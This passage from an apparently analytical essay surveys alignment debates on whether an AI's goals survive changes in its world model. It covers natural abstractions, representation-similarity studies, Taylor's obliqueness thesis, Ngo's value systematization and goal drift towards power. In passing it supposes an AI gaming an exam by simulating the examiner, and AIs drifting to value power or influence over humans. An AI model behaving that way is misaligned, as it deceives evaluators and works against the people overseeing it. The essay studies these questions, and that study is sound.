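Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder than what he wrote in 2022. He expected some overlap on concepts that are only for predicting the natural world, and said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap on concepts about actions and what an agent can do with things, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals as well as the environment.

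Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". Nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and an AI may have no concept that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky allowed that this concept may still be general enough to map onto the AI's concepts. But he considered human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. If he is right, a goal about diamonds is more likely to survive a change in world model than a goal about human welfare.

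Separately, he worried that machine learning cannot reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if the AI has the right concept. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. Wentworth doubted it, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to reliably point an AI in an intended direction either.

### The dispute over "marriage"

One commenter in the thread gave "easy to understand" and "appealing" as examples of reflective concepts, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that are not reflective. Another objected to calling "marriage" non-reflective, because after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while a secular friend might say they had. The answer seems to depend on how much weight the speaker gives to law, religion and custom.

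This shows that people use one word for several concepts, which is a separate issue from reflectiveness. Once someone specifies marriage under canon law, the answer no longer depends on the speaker's internals, and the friend can work out the couple's status as well as the priest can. But Yudkowsky's own example can be specified in the same way, which is a problem for his argument. "Easy to understand" becomes "easy for a typical adult to understand", a fact about adults that a machine could learn from exam results even if it had never made an effort. A third commenter made roughly this point, adding that he could probably learn to predict what an alien species values without using any of the machinery he uses to reflect on himself.

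The argument for calling human values reflective is that many of them concern people's own states. People want to be happy, avoid pain and have some control over their futures. By contrast, if a robot's goal is to minimize the amount of blue in the universe, that goal concerns the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

Both sides can be right, because whether a concept is reflective depends on who is using it. People can easily apply "painful" by consulting their own nervous systems, while an AI would have to treat pain as a complicated fact about an external object. Yudkowsky's category therefore identifies concepts that an AI would not acquire automatically, but it doesn't show that an AI could not form them.

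### What a good predictor of people needs

An AI may have a strong reason to form concepts of human values. Anything that people strongly influence, such as an election or a housing market, depends on what goes on inside people, as their values do. One commenter argued that an efficient model of such things would include human values as fairly explicit variables, because predicting people takes little computation when they are treated as pursuing goals. With less confidence, he extended this to the values people would arrive at after more thought. He gave the example of watching a young cousin grow up, when he finds it useful to have an idea of what the cousin will come to care about.

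Someone objected that the values people profess differ from what they pursue. The reply was that a good predictor would represent both, since people use their professed values to model themselves and this self-image affects what they do. Representing what people are failing to articulate would also help it predict them, much as knowing the correct answer helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. The objector agreed that an AI could understand all this, but doubted that human values are coherent in circumstances very different from the ones people know.

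The argument is convincing that the concepts humans use will be available in an AI's world model, which is all its proposer claimed. He saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to be related to its representation of human values.

Wentworth, arguing a position he does not hold, described a hypothetical AI to which the argument would not apply because it models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model would contain people, because it simulates them, but no step of its reasoning would use the concept of a person or a preference. It could pass an exam by simulating the examiner and writing whatever marks on paper lead to a high grade. Another participant replied that an AI this capable could surely work out what humans mean by a word when asked.

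Another commenter saw the danger in cases where there is nobody to ask. As long as a real person is present to approve or disapprove, the AI only has to predict that person's behaviour, which it can do in any ontology. If it has to act on what a person would have approved of, it must rely on an internal stand-in for a person, which may resemble one only in situations that came up in training. This matters because an agent would mostly apply a goal such as "what people would accept on reflection" to situations nobody has reviewed.

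The quantum simulator is computationally infeasible, as the participants knew. There is also a limit to how alien a dangerous AI can be. One commenter observed that a system with no access to human concepts could not read human textbooks, so it would have to rediscover science by slow experiment. A system that can follow the textbooks already grasps some human concepts and can probably extend that understanding to human values. This is a strong argument against a totally alien AI, but a weaker one against Yudkowsky's later position, which allows an AI to share human concepts of physics and differ on values.

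### Similar minds or a structured world

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post, argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and someone who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one.

The post illustrates the effect of limited memory with a game on a board of 36 black or white pixels. The player moves a cursor and flips pixels, and scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with ample memory can list what to do at every pixel separately, but one that has to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Changing the goal also changes the concepts. If the points are for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central square, the short program will use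 "rim" and "centre" instead. The post concludes that the hypothesis needs so many conditions, including similar goals, that it comes close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

Wentworth accepted that the systems must share an environment but denied that they need similar senses, although he expects systems with very different senses to need more capability to converge. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He said that his hypothesis would be falsified most clearly if, among other things, systems with different limits and goals failed to converge even after becoming capable at a broad range of tasks. He expects weaker or narrower systems to use only some of the natural concepts, drawn from the same discrete set.

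Wentworth argues that reasoning both correctly and efficiently requires natural abstractions. A system can always do without a concept and reason correctly at a lower level, but this may take exponentially more computation, as a full quantum simulation would, or exponentially more training data. If the system instead uses a concept that does not fit the world, its predictions will be wrong.

The pixel game does not test this claim. If the starting colours are independent and random, no pixel carries information about any other, so the board has no structure to summarize and only the goal shapes the player's concepts. The real world does have such structure. One commenter also pointed out that if both players used the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. However, Wentworth's proviso about broad capability makes his hypothesis hard to refute with any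 existing system, because a defender can always say that a system that fails to converge is too narrow.

The dispute matters more for whether an AI shares human concepts than for whether a single agent's goals survive. An agent that improves its world model usually keeps its goal, most of its senses and its surroundings, so even an explanation based on similarity predicts that it will keep many of its concepts. Its memory and computing power are most likely to change. If the short pixel program gained memory, it might switch to a list of 36 separate rules and stop using "top half", though the concept could still be recovered from the list.

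### Goals, instruments and a box of gas

Critics have also applied the argument about goals to pressure, the standard example of a natural abstraction. Pressure seems useless to an agent that cares only about where one particular molecule is, so it may not be a summary that every agent would want.

Wentworth answers that this molecule's motion is chaotic, like that of the balls in a box. Without extremely precise measurements, the agent can't predict the molecule's future any better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow, so they remain a sufficient summary even for this odd goal. If the goal concerns a digit of the position so fine that nothing the agent can observe helps to predict it, the agent has no use for any summary.

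He concedes that this makes natural abstractions depend on the observer to some extent, since an agent with different instruments might need a different summary. But he expects this dependence to fade in agents with general intelligence. In a game whose winning condition becomes known only near the end, a player does best by collecting resources and information that would help with any condition, which requires many concepts. Such an agent can also acquire new concepts as it needs them, as people did with infrared.

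But learning a concept from the world is easier than working out which concept another agent is using. A box of gas has one useful summary, whereas a city has an enormous number at many levels of detail, and any agent learns only the few that serve its purposes. An agent's final goal may also involve a concept that isn't useful for anything else. Someone who studied only animals probably wouldn't arrive at the concept of a kosher animal, although someone who studied people would.

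However, the dependence of concepts on goals mostly helps an agent's own goals survive. A concept that appears in the agent's goal stays useful to that agent for as long as it has the goal, even if no one else would use the concept. The dependence would make the goal harder for outsiders to read.

### Human data at a human scale

Current AI systems are a special case because so much of their data comes from people. Cameras record the band of light that human eyes can see, at frame rates that suit human perception, and people point them at things they find worth photographing. Text is organized around human categories. A vision model and a language model that both represent cars may have learned what is common to how people photograph and describe cars. Adding satellite images or medical scans would broaden the sample, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to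 aim them.

Networks are also becoming more alike. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists shared representations among the regularities that have appeared as the field "scaled up and converged on best practices". If researchers build similar networks and train them on similar data, the representations those networks share are weak evidence about minds in general.

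Some critics go further and argue from physics that no single ontology exists for learners to converge on. Each physical theory works at its own scale, and the transitions between theories are often not smooth. For example, ray optics cannot describe the patterns that appear where light rays come to a focus, and wave optics yields them only after special mathematical treatment. A learner with data from every scale might therefore end up with a patchwork of theories, but this need not harm a goal. Physicists use ray optics and wave optics side by side, and a concept from one theory remains available when the learner adds another.

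The argument about data is harder to answer. It also applies to almost all of the measurements that follow.

### Comparing representations

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks' representations cannot be compared number by number, because each network arranges its numbers differently. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

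Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, based on such comparisons. It holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Later work has narrowed this claim considerably.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measures of similarity between networks rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. One of these measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs in one network with that in the other, and a score of 1 means that the patterns match. With n inputs and d numbers per representation, the score for unrelated representations grows roughly as d/n when d is small compared with n. For random noise the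 score is about d/(n + d), by a calculation that is not in the paper. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 numbers per representation, two sets of noise would score about 0.8.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 80-layer networks have 6,400, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

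Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by keeping one network's representations in order, shuffling the other's so that the inputs no longer corresponded, and recomputing the score many times. An observed score counts only to the extent that it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. If the observed score is the best match over all pairs of layers, each shuffled score must also be the best match over all pairs.

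After this correction, the convergence that global measures such as CKA had shown largely disappeared. Networks still tended to have the same inputs close together, including when image models were compared with text models, but the distances between inputs no longer matched, even at short range. The neighbour measure takes each input's k closest inputs in both networks and counts how many are the same. The overlap expected by chance among n inputs is k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, whatever the width of the networks.

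*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks criteria for agreement between models from weakest to strongest. Huh and colleagues claimed convergence, which is the strongest form, but their evidence is neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest.

Neighbour overlap can miss differences at the edges of a concept, which matter when a goal is stated in terms of that concept. Two networks could both place diamonds nearest to other diamonds and still differ on whether a lattice of carbon-14 counts as one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection, that the hypothesis has no adequate criterion for what a representation is about, so accidental correlation may pass for real representation. Neighbour overlap is still evidence that models group familiar things in similar ways, which is a precondition for shared concepts.

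### Agreement where models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models' internal representations were more similar on problems few models solved than on problems most solved. If models converged because they got the world right, the reverse should hold. The study covered 16 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. In the core group of 14 models, the average CKA (centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similar representations are) was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Adding the two largest models gave nearly the same gap.

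Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because there are few correct ways to do it, while other fields have many ways to reach a right answer. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

The CKA figures may reflect noise, since each group had only about 200 problems and a model's representations contain far more numbers than that. The neighbour measure is a useful check. With five neighbours and 201 problems, chance overlap is 2.5%, but the observed overlap was 64.5% on hard problems and 58.4% on easy ones, so the pattern is probably real, though modest.

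Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the representation whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. This resembles Yudkowsky's expectation that minds will share more of their description of the world than of their concepts for acting in it. But the models have different output vocabularies, so their final layers must differ somewhat even if they use the same concepts. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

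Another experiment tested for shared information about whether an answer was right. A classifier trained on one model's representations predicted whether another model's answers were right with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant information from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. Because the shared signal is so faint, its small effect on behaviour is weak evidence about concepts in general.

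The result that most challenges the convergence view is that untrained networks, with randomly chosen parameters, agreed more than trained ones. Training lowered CKA from 0.864 to 0.612 and the neighbour measure from 0.592 to 0.435. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their agreement must come from their common design and inputs. Usama and Chang conclude that the agreement left after training is a residue of shared architecture and data. That doesn't quite follow, since training could destroy one kind of agreement and create another. But the result does mean that a high similarity score alone is not evidence of shared concepts.

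### Translating without a dictionary

A stronger test of shared structure is whether one model's representations can be translated into another's without any examples of matching pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces to represent the meaning of a whole passage. They trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, using different passages for each model.

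The translator's output had to be statistically indistinguishable from the target model's embeddings and preserve the similarities between passages. A passage's embedding, translated into the other model's space and back, had to return nearly to where it started. De Blanc imposed much the same round-trip requirement on his maps between corridors, so the experiment is in effect a large-scale search for a translation map.

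Jha and colleagues then gave the translator new passages in batches of 8,192 and checked whether each translation was closer to the correct target than to any other. In six of the 20 combinations in their main table, the original embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation, so those combinations are little evidence that the translator works. In the other 14, the untranslated embeddings almost never matched, and the translator succeeded on 82% to 100% of passages. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

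This is the best evidence so far that separately trained models share detailed structure. It becomes much weaker on unfamiliar material. The translators had learned from Wikipedia answers and the questions people ask of them, and the researchers also tried them on tweets and hospital records:

| From → to | Questions and Wikipedia | Tweets | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
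| Stella → GTR | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Granite → GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR → E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The average closeness of a translation to its target barely changed. From GTR to E5, it was 0.83 on the familiar material and 0.82 on hospital records, where 1 is perfect. The translations still landed in the right region, but hospital records are so alike that this no longer identified the right one. As in the corridor, coarse distinctions carried over better than fine ones. This translator would do a poor job of preserving a goal that depended on telling one patient's record from another's.

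Most of the models were also small, with 109 to 278 million parameters. All of them learned from human text, so the experiment cannot distinguish structure in the world from structure in what people write about it.

### A peak near human ability

Some alignment researchers conjecture that a system's overlap with human concepts rises until the system is about as capable as a person and then falls. The rise is easy to believe, because a stronger learner can acquire more of the concepts people use. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of a tarantula, which will not acquire the concept of Bulgaria however much history it is taught. The fall could happen because a system beyond human ability could track distinctions that no person can hold in mind, and would have less need of shortcuts that suit a human brain.

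Wentworth's argument about computation gives a reason to doubt the fall. If doing without natural concepts takes exponentially more computation, a system with a thousand times a person's computing power still could not do without most of them, so it would add new concepts and keep most of the old ones.

Overlap could fall because a system adds new concepts, or because it loses human concepts or moves their boundaries. Only losing human concepts or moving their boundaries would threaten a goal stated in them. Suppose that people have 10,000 concepts and a very capable system has all of them and 90,000 more. Only a tenth of the system's concepts would be familiar to people, and its reasoning might be nearly impossible to follow, but it would still have every concept the goal needed.

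The measurements described here cannot show whether there is a peak. They compare models with other models, which could drift away from human concepts together while still agreeing with each other. The language models that Usama and Chang tested answered between 24.5% and 80.1% of the problems correctly, so results from even the best of them are weak evidence about systems well beyond human ability. Uncorrected similarity scores rise with network size for purely statistical reasons, which could hide a real decline. People made the sentences and pictures used as test inputs, so distinctions that people never draw are unlikely to show up in them.

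A better test would directly compare people with systems both less and more capable than humans in some field, including systems that learned mostly from simulations or data from instruments. It would also have to examine cases near the boundaries of human concepts.

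## The view that deeper models pull goals away from where they began

An agent could keep every concept it started with and still come to want something else. Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, thinks agents' values generally change as the agents become more intelligent. She calls her view the obliqueness thesis and defends it against two alternatives. One is the strong orthogonality thesis, that goals are independent of intelligence apart from the difficulty of achieving them. The other is what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

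Taylor thinks greater intelligence changes an agent's values as well as its beliefs, but doesn't bring all agents to the same values. She denies that an agent separates neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. She guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off" from each other, or nearly diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what question she is answering.

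One of her arguments starts with weak agents, whose preferences will often be inconsistent because no agent with limited computing power can weigh every outcome in a complex environment by its exact probability and utility. A stronger agent has a reason to remove the inconsistencies. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it a small fee for each swap until it is back with the option it started with. Once it has fixed this, it wants something slightly different from what it wanted before. This argument is convincing for inconsistent preferences, but a goal like "as many paperclips as possible" has no such inconsistency to remove.

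Taylor also points out that observing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 1/3 and dry weather 2/3. A second agent doubles the odds of rain, making the two equally likely, but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain. The second agent's score for every plan is exactly three quarters of the first's, so they always make the same choices. Since nobody expects an agent's beliefs to be independent of its intelligence, Taylor doubts that its values are independent of it either.

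She considers this a weaker argument, and it doesn't produce drift by itself. If both agents see the same forecast and update correctly, the second agent's odds on rain are still twice the first's, and the same halved stakes still compensate for the difference.

### The argument from ontological change

Taylor's main argument about world models starts from the premises that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies and that people most naturally write a utility function in the terms of some ontology. She concludes that an agent's intelligence is correlated with its utility function, because both are connected to its ontology. This contradicts the strong orthogonality thesis. Taylor is not convinced that there is a satisfactory way for the agent to avoid this problem by translating its old utility function into the terms of its new ontology. She has studied the question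 for some time and says nobody has found one.

Taylor's argument depends on that answer. Restating a goal in new terms doesn't necessarily change the goal, just as a cook who switches from ounces to grams rewrites every recipe but bakes the same cakes. The argument therefore works only if the translation distorts the goal.

She thinks it usually will. Ideally, the new ontology would match the old one on everything the old one covers and only add detail, but physics has not developed this way. She compares the problem to having the wrong plan of a house. If the house has more rooms than the plan shows, and they connect differently, you can't lay the plan over the real layout without stretching it. An agent could choose a measure of distortion and minimize it, as de Blanc did for his corridor, but Taylor sees no reason to think any particular measure is right. Choosing one looks to her more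 like a preference than a matter of rationality.

Relativity gives an example. Suppose an agent wants as much pleasure over time as possible and believes, like Newton, that time is the same for everyone. Then it learns that moving clocks run slow. Clocks on an airliner and on the ground disagree by only about one part in a trillion, so the old goal is still clear for ordinary purposes. Near the speed of light, however, it matters which clock the agent uses to measure pleasure, and neither the old goal nor the new physics settles that. If the agent uses a clock on the ground, a happy traveller's pleasure lasts longer, so the agent has a reason to launch happy people into space at enormous speed. If it uses each person's own clock, travellers experience less pleasure before any given date on the ground, so it has a reason to keep everyone still.

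Many everyday concepts are at less risk when the model changes. Where Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem applies, the old concept is a function of the new model's variables, so it carries over without being redefined. The theorem doesn't help with the choice of clock, because the two models make different predictions about fast travellers.

Taylor also claims that paperclips are most relevant to minds of around human intelligence and become less natural in the ontologies of smarter ones. The claim is easy to accept for minds below human level, since a mouse has no use for the concept of a paperclip. For minds above human level, she argues that goals are easier to specify if they reuse parts of the agent's mental machinery, so some combinations of goal and intelligence are more likely than others. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gives the more extreme example that nobody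 thinks a superintelligence is as likely as a person to have goals about souls, or about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

These claims are about which agents are common, not whether a particular agent that wants paperclips would stop wanting them. Paperclip goals could be rare among very intelligent agents even if no agent ever gave one up, because agents with other goals might arise more often.

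### Logical induction and symmetries

Taylor's most technical argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats the probabilities as prices in a market, where a growing number of programs bet on the statements and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets.

Some statements are undecidable, meaning that no proof will ever settle them. Their probabilities can end up almost anywhere as long as they are consistent with the others, which Taylor counts as evidence against the diagonality thesis. Treating these probabilities as the agent's fixed values and all the others as its beliefs has two problems. It is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and their probabilities also shift predictably as the algorithm makes them more consistent with each other.

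Taylor then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the language, so that the market also sets prices on statements about how good outcomes are. As the reasoning continues, these prices will become more consistent and more plausible given one another. The symbol's interpretation will therefore change, though different agents may arrive at different interpretations.

Whether this amounts to a change of goal depends on how the designers introduced the symbol. If they defined it as the number of paperclips, then changes in the prices are discoveries about a fixed goal, much as adding up a bill reveals a total that was already settled. If they supplied only sample judgments that some outcomes are better than others, most statements about utility are undecidable, and the agent fills the gaps through later reasoning. The early goal was then incomplete, and many later goals would fit it equally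 well. Human values are closer to the second case, since people learn them largely from examples.

Taylor also argues that reflection reveals symmetries among the things an agent cares about. For example, someone may believe he is the same person as yesterday because he is made of the same atoms, and then learn that physics does not distinguish between arrangements that differ only by a swap of identical atoms. Someone else may realize that people are far too cautious about bets, because only an implausible utility function would justify such caution. Taylor says that people who have thought more about these questions are more likely to accept such conclusions, and she expects a superintelligence to find further symmetries.

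The example of the atoms shows how a goal can fail completely. The agent wanted one particular atom on the left and its twin on the right. The new model merges that arrangement and its reverse into a single state, so no utility function on the new states can rank one above the other. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, argues that some utility functions do not map coherently onto the physics of our universe, and that minds with such functions would not achieve their aims.

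But physics doesn't force anyone to change how they bet. People revise such preferences only if they want their values to be consistent, and those who want this are probably more likely to spend years thinking about the subject, so the pattern Taylor describes is weaker evidence about minds in general. The argument also has little effect on a paperclip maximizer, which already treats every paperclip alike.

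### Ngo's value systematization

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent might simplify its values by learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to the history of science, in which Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A scientist has to balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, and Ngo thinks an agent systematizing its values has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism.

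For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only because of its effects on welfare, and start lying whenever lying is useful. She still has the concept of honesty and applies it to the same statements, but she no longer values honesty for its own sake. Ngo suggests that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might similarly come to see them all as ways of gaining power over the world.

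Training could produce this effect because neural networks are biased towards simple solutions, and the bias may apply to values as well as beliefs. An AI might also reason deliberately about which new value best covers its old ones. Ngo calls all this very speculative. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data, and so need to simplify more. He also describes an opposite process, in which training in a narrow setting replaces a broad value, such as acquiring resources, with a specific one, such as acquiring money.

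One commenter asked why an agent would accept such a change to its goals. If it values three things and discovers a simple principle behind them, it still values the three things. It might use the principle as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would keep checking the results against those three things.

The commenter argued that an agent can add a higher level to its world model without disturbing the levels below, just as people learn to reason about social groups and countries without changing how they think about individual friends. An agent that loves only Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy because Alice and Bob live in it, but it would still care about everyone else only as a way to help those two. Likewise, an agent that wants a certain gear to turn once a minute can learn what the whole machine is for and still want the gear to turn once a minute.

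Ngo replied that even the goal about the gear could change. The gear will wear down, so the agent will have to decide what counts as the same gear. Under relativity, how fast it turns depends on the observer. The agent may also realize that it cared about whichever gear drives the piston, and that a different gear does. The commenter thought these examples involved either a mistake in the agent's model of the gear or a discovery about what it had wanted all along, and that just adding another level to the model would cause neither.

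By the end they disagreed about less. Ngo accepted that an agent has no reason to change a value if the value doesn't conflict with its other values and its model is accurate at the level where the value applies, but he pointed out that every real agent has an incomplete ontology. He expects an agent to systematize its values if it prefers simple ones, or if it wants its preferences to cover a wide range of situations. The commenter thought the preference for simplicity would have to be very strong to outweigh the values it was simplifying, and noted that having no values at all would be simplest.

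### Competition between agents

An April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, goes further than Taylor by proposing a direction for the drift. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality. But it argues that a paperclip goal takes extra work to maintain, because each time the agent's ontology changes, the agent has to translate again between physics and the everyday idea of a piece of bent wire. A competitor that pursues intelligence or power for its own sake avoids this work and may win. On this view, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, goals under selection tend towards the pursuit of intelligence itself.

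This is mostly an argument about which agents survive. Defeating a paperclip maximizer doesn't change what it means by "paperclip" or how much it wants paperclips. A critic made a related objection that even the strong orthogonality thesis is about minds that someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design. The critic added that everyone already agrees competition favours some goals over others.

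In the essay, lumpenspace also argues that goals change inside a single mind, citing human curiosity. A primitive urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. People do have interests that their ancestors could not have described, but these have mostly been added to older ones, and lumpenspace concedes that people remain attached to food and sex.

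### Quantum mechanics and the loss of faith

In the discussion of the essay, one reader pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or give up sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. That course involves an enormous change of ontology. As another participant described it, the universe goes from having a single history to having a branching tree of weighted histories, and even the tree is not a basic part of the theory.

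Someone else offered losing faith in an all-powerful, good God as a counterexample, since this can change a person's goals and values a great deal. They expected discoveries about personal identity to also be more disruptive than learning that solid objects are really interacting forces.

Quantum mechanics makes almost the same predictions about paintings and lovers as the student's old model. But a believer who becomes an atheist changes her expectations about prayer and life after death, and no longer thinks that the being she wanted to please exists. Whether a goal survives depends on whether the new model still contains the thing the person cares about, and a radical change in fundamental physics need not remove it. The translatability theorem would also lead us to expect this.

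In the essay, lumpenspace objected that a physics course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. The reader answered that if goals change only when intelligence increases enormously, the increase itself may change them, and the change of ontology may be a side effect.

The students are still a fairly weak test, because they added a new model without replacing the old one. They continue to think about their friends in everyday terms and use quantum mechanics only for physics problems. That fits the argument about levels, but it doesn't show what would happen to an agent that discarded its everyday model.

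### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes what an agent should do when its old concepts turn out not to be basic. It imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, but its members feel nothing when they picture moving particles. They could conclude that heat is an illusion and despair, or they could decide that warm water really is warm, that its warmth consists of this motion, and that they will now value the motion. The article recommends the second response as a default. If X turns out to be made of Y, the agent should feel about Y as it felt about X.

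This is a recommendation, not a prediction. An agent that has lost all its feelings about warmth and an agent that values disordered motion are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. A confused person therefore can't choose which to become just by wanting to be consistent. Arbital appeals instead to the intuitions of people who are still confused, who would find it silly to end up valuing nothing.

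Taylor could accept much of this, since she also thinks the new ontology does not determine the new goal. But the example counts against her claim that translation is generally unsatisfactory. Particles pass their motion from hot things to cold ones and break the bonds in ice, so the new theory explains everything heat was thought to do. An agent that valued heat could value this motion instead, with no obvious distortion of its goal.

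The rescue would be harder if the species had also counted the heat of chili peppers as valuable warmth. It would then have to decide whether to value two physically different things or change its mind about one of them. It would also be harder if the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid was what made warmth good. The species could value whatever in the new physics is most similar to caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests instead going back to the original feeling about warmth and attaching it to the true explanation, because everything in between rested on a mistake.

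Someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and who then stops believing in God, could look for the nearest thing to a God, but she would probably do better to return to the moral feelings she had before she adopted the theory. It is less clear how much of her later thinking she should discard. The belief that God created all souls equal helped persuade people that slavery was wrong, and few people would now give up that conclusion because they reject the premise. Arbital describes several possible rules for such cases without choosing one.

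Going back also requires a basis for the goal that came before the theory. People had feelings about warmth before they had any theory of it, but an artificial agent whose only goal was an explicit rule about caloric fluid would have no such basis, so it would have to find a substitute or do without.

### What would make an agent stop wanting paperclips

Suppose a refined model has no basic object called a paperclip, but the agent can still compute the number of paperclips from the model's variables. The agent then needs some reason beyond the change in its model to stop wanting paperclips.

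Any agent that runs mines and factories needs a model of steel and wire whatever its goal is, and once it has that model, recognizing paperclips takes little extra computation. This counts against the possibility that translating a paperclip goal into a deeper model takes too much computation. A rival agent that wants intelligence would need to translate its goal too, since neither intelligence nor bent wire is a basic quantity in physics. The paperclip agent can also put off most of the work until it has gathered the resources it means to turn into paperclips.

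Even a small slowdown could matter in a long competition. If the agent grew 1% more slowly than a rival that started at the same size, it would have doubled only 99 times when the rival had doubled a hundred times, and would be half as large. Being smaller might make the agent lose a war, but it would not change the agent's desire for paperclips.

Ambiguity is a more serious problem. The agent will eventually have to decide whether something counts as a paperclip if it is only a few hundred atoms long, or if nobody could use it to hold paper. Taylor expects its answers to depend partly on its starting point and partly on its reflection, which seems right. These decisions affect what the agent makes, even though its goal is still to make paperclips. If the agent only settles open cases, the concept becomes more precise and its clear examples stay the same, but if new decisions can overturn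 old ones, the concept could change a lot over many refinements.

Only a drive to simplify would make the agent abandon paperclips while it still knew exactly what they were. Ngo's process merges several values, so an agent with one clear goal has little to merge. Goal-content integrity also gives it a reason to protect that goal. An agent still in training is more vulnerable to losing its goal, because training can change its values whether or not it wants them changed.

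It is also doubtful that intelligence makes goals simpler overall. A commenter on a later post by Ngo observed that a dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. A brilliant mathematician may understand calculus more compactly than other people, but he also wants to prove theorems that most of them couldn't state.

The argument for drift is therefore strongest for agents with many vague, conflicting values. That describes people fairly well, and perhaps AI systems that learn from human approval. The argument applies least to the paperclip maximizer, the example both sides usually discuss.

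### Where the drift might end

Ngo gives a reason to think the drift might stop. He argues that even a superintelligence would not describe everything in terms of particles, because its world model would have many levels, as a person's does. Values such as maximizing intelligence or power could therefore still be simple for it to represent.

Together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, this suggests a hybrid view in which goals drift until they are stated in natural concepts and then stop changing. Later world models would keep those concepts, so changes of ontology would no longer disturb the goal, and it would already be so simple that simplifying it further would gain little. A goal about temperature could last, while one about a single time shared by everyone might not.

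The agent would still need some conservatism, since an empty goal is simpler than any other. With enough conservatism, it would probably settle on a natural concept close to what it already valued, so different agents could end up with different goals. That fits Taylor's thesis better than it fits the idea that everything tends towards intelligence. It would partly restore the orthogonality thesis, because beyond a certain point greater intelligence would no longer change an agent's goal, though not every goal could survive to that point.

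The hybrid view makes the end point more predictable, but it gives little reason to expect a humane one. Suffering may be as natural a concept as happiness. Power is probably a more natural concept than human flourishing, because an agent has to understand power to deal with any rival, but has to understand human flourishing only to deal with people. Ngo thinks flourishing might be nearly as simple a concept as power. If he is right, an AI that started with mostly decent values could settle on it. Other end points he considers possible include benevolence towards other agents, which might be good for people, and influence over humans, which probably would not be.

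If Yudkowsky is right that human values are heavily reflective, they may not be natural concepts, and an agent that drifted towards natural concepts would move away from human values. Something like this happens to the person who gives up honesty for the general welfare. Welfare is a simpler and broader goal, but her friends can no longer rely on what she tells them.

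## Whether misaligned goals are protected too

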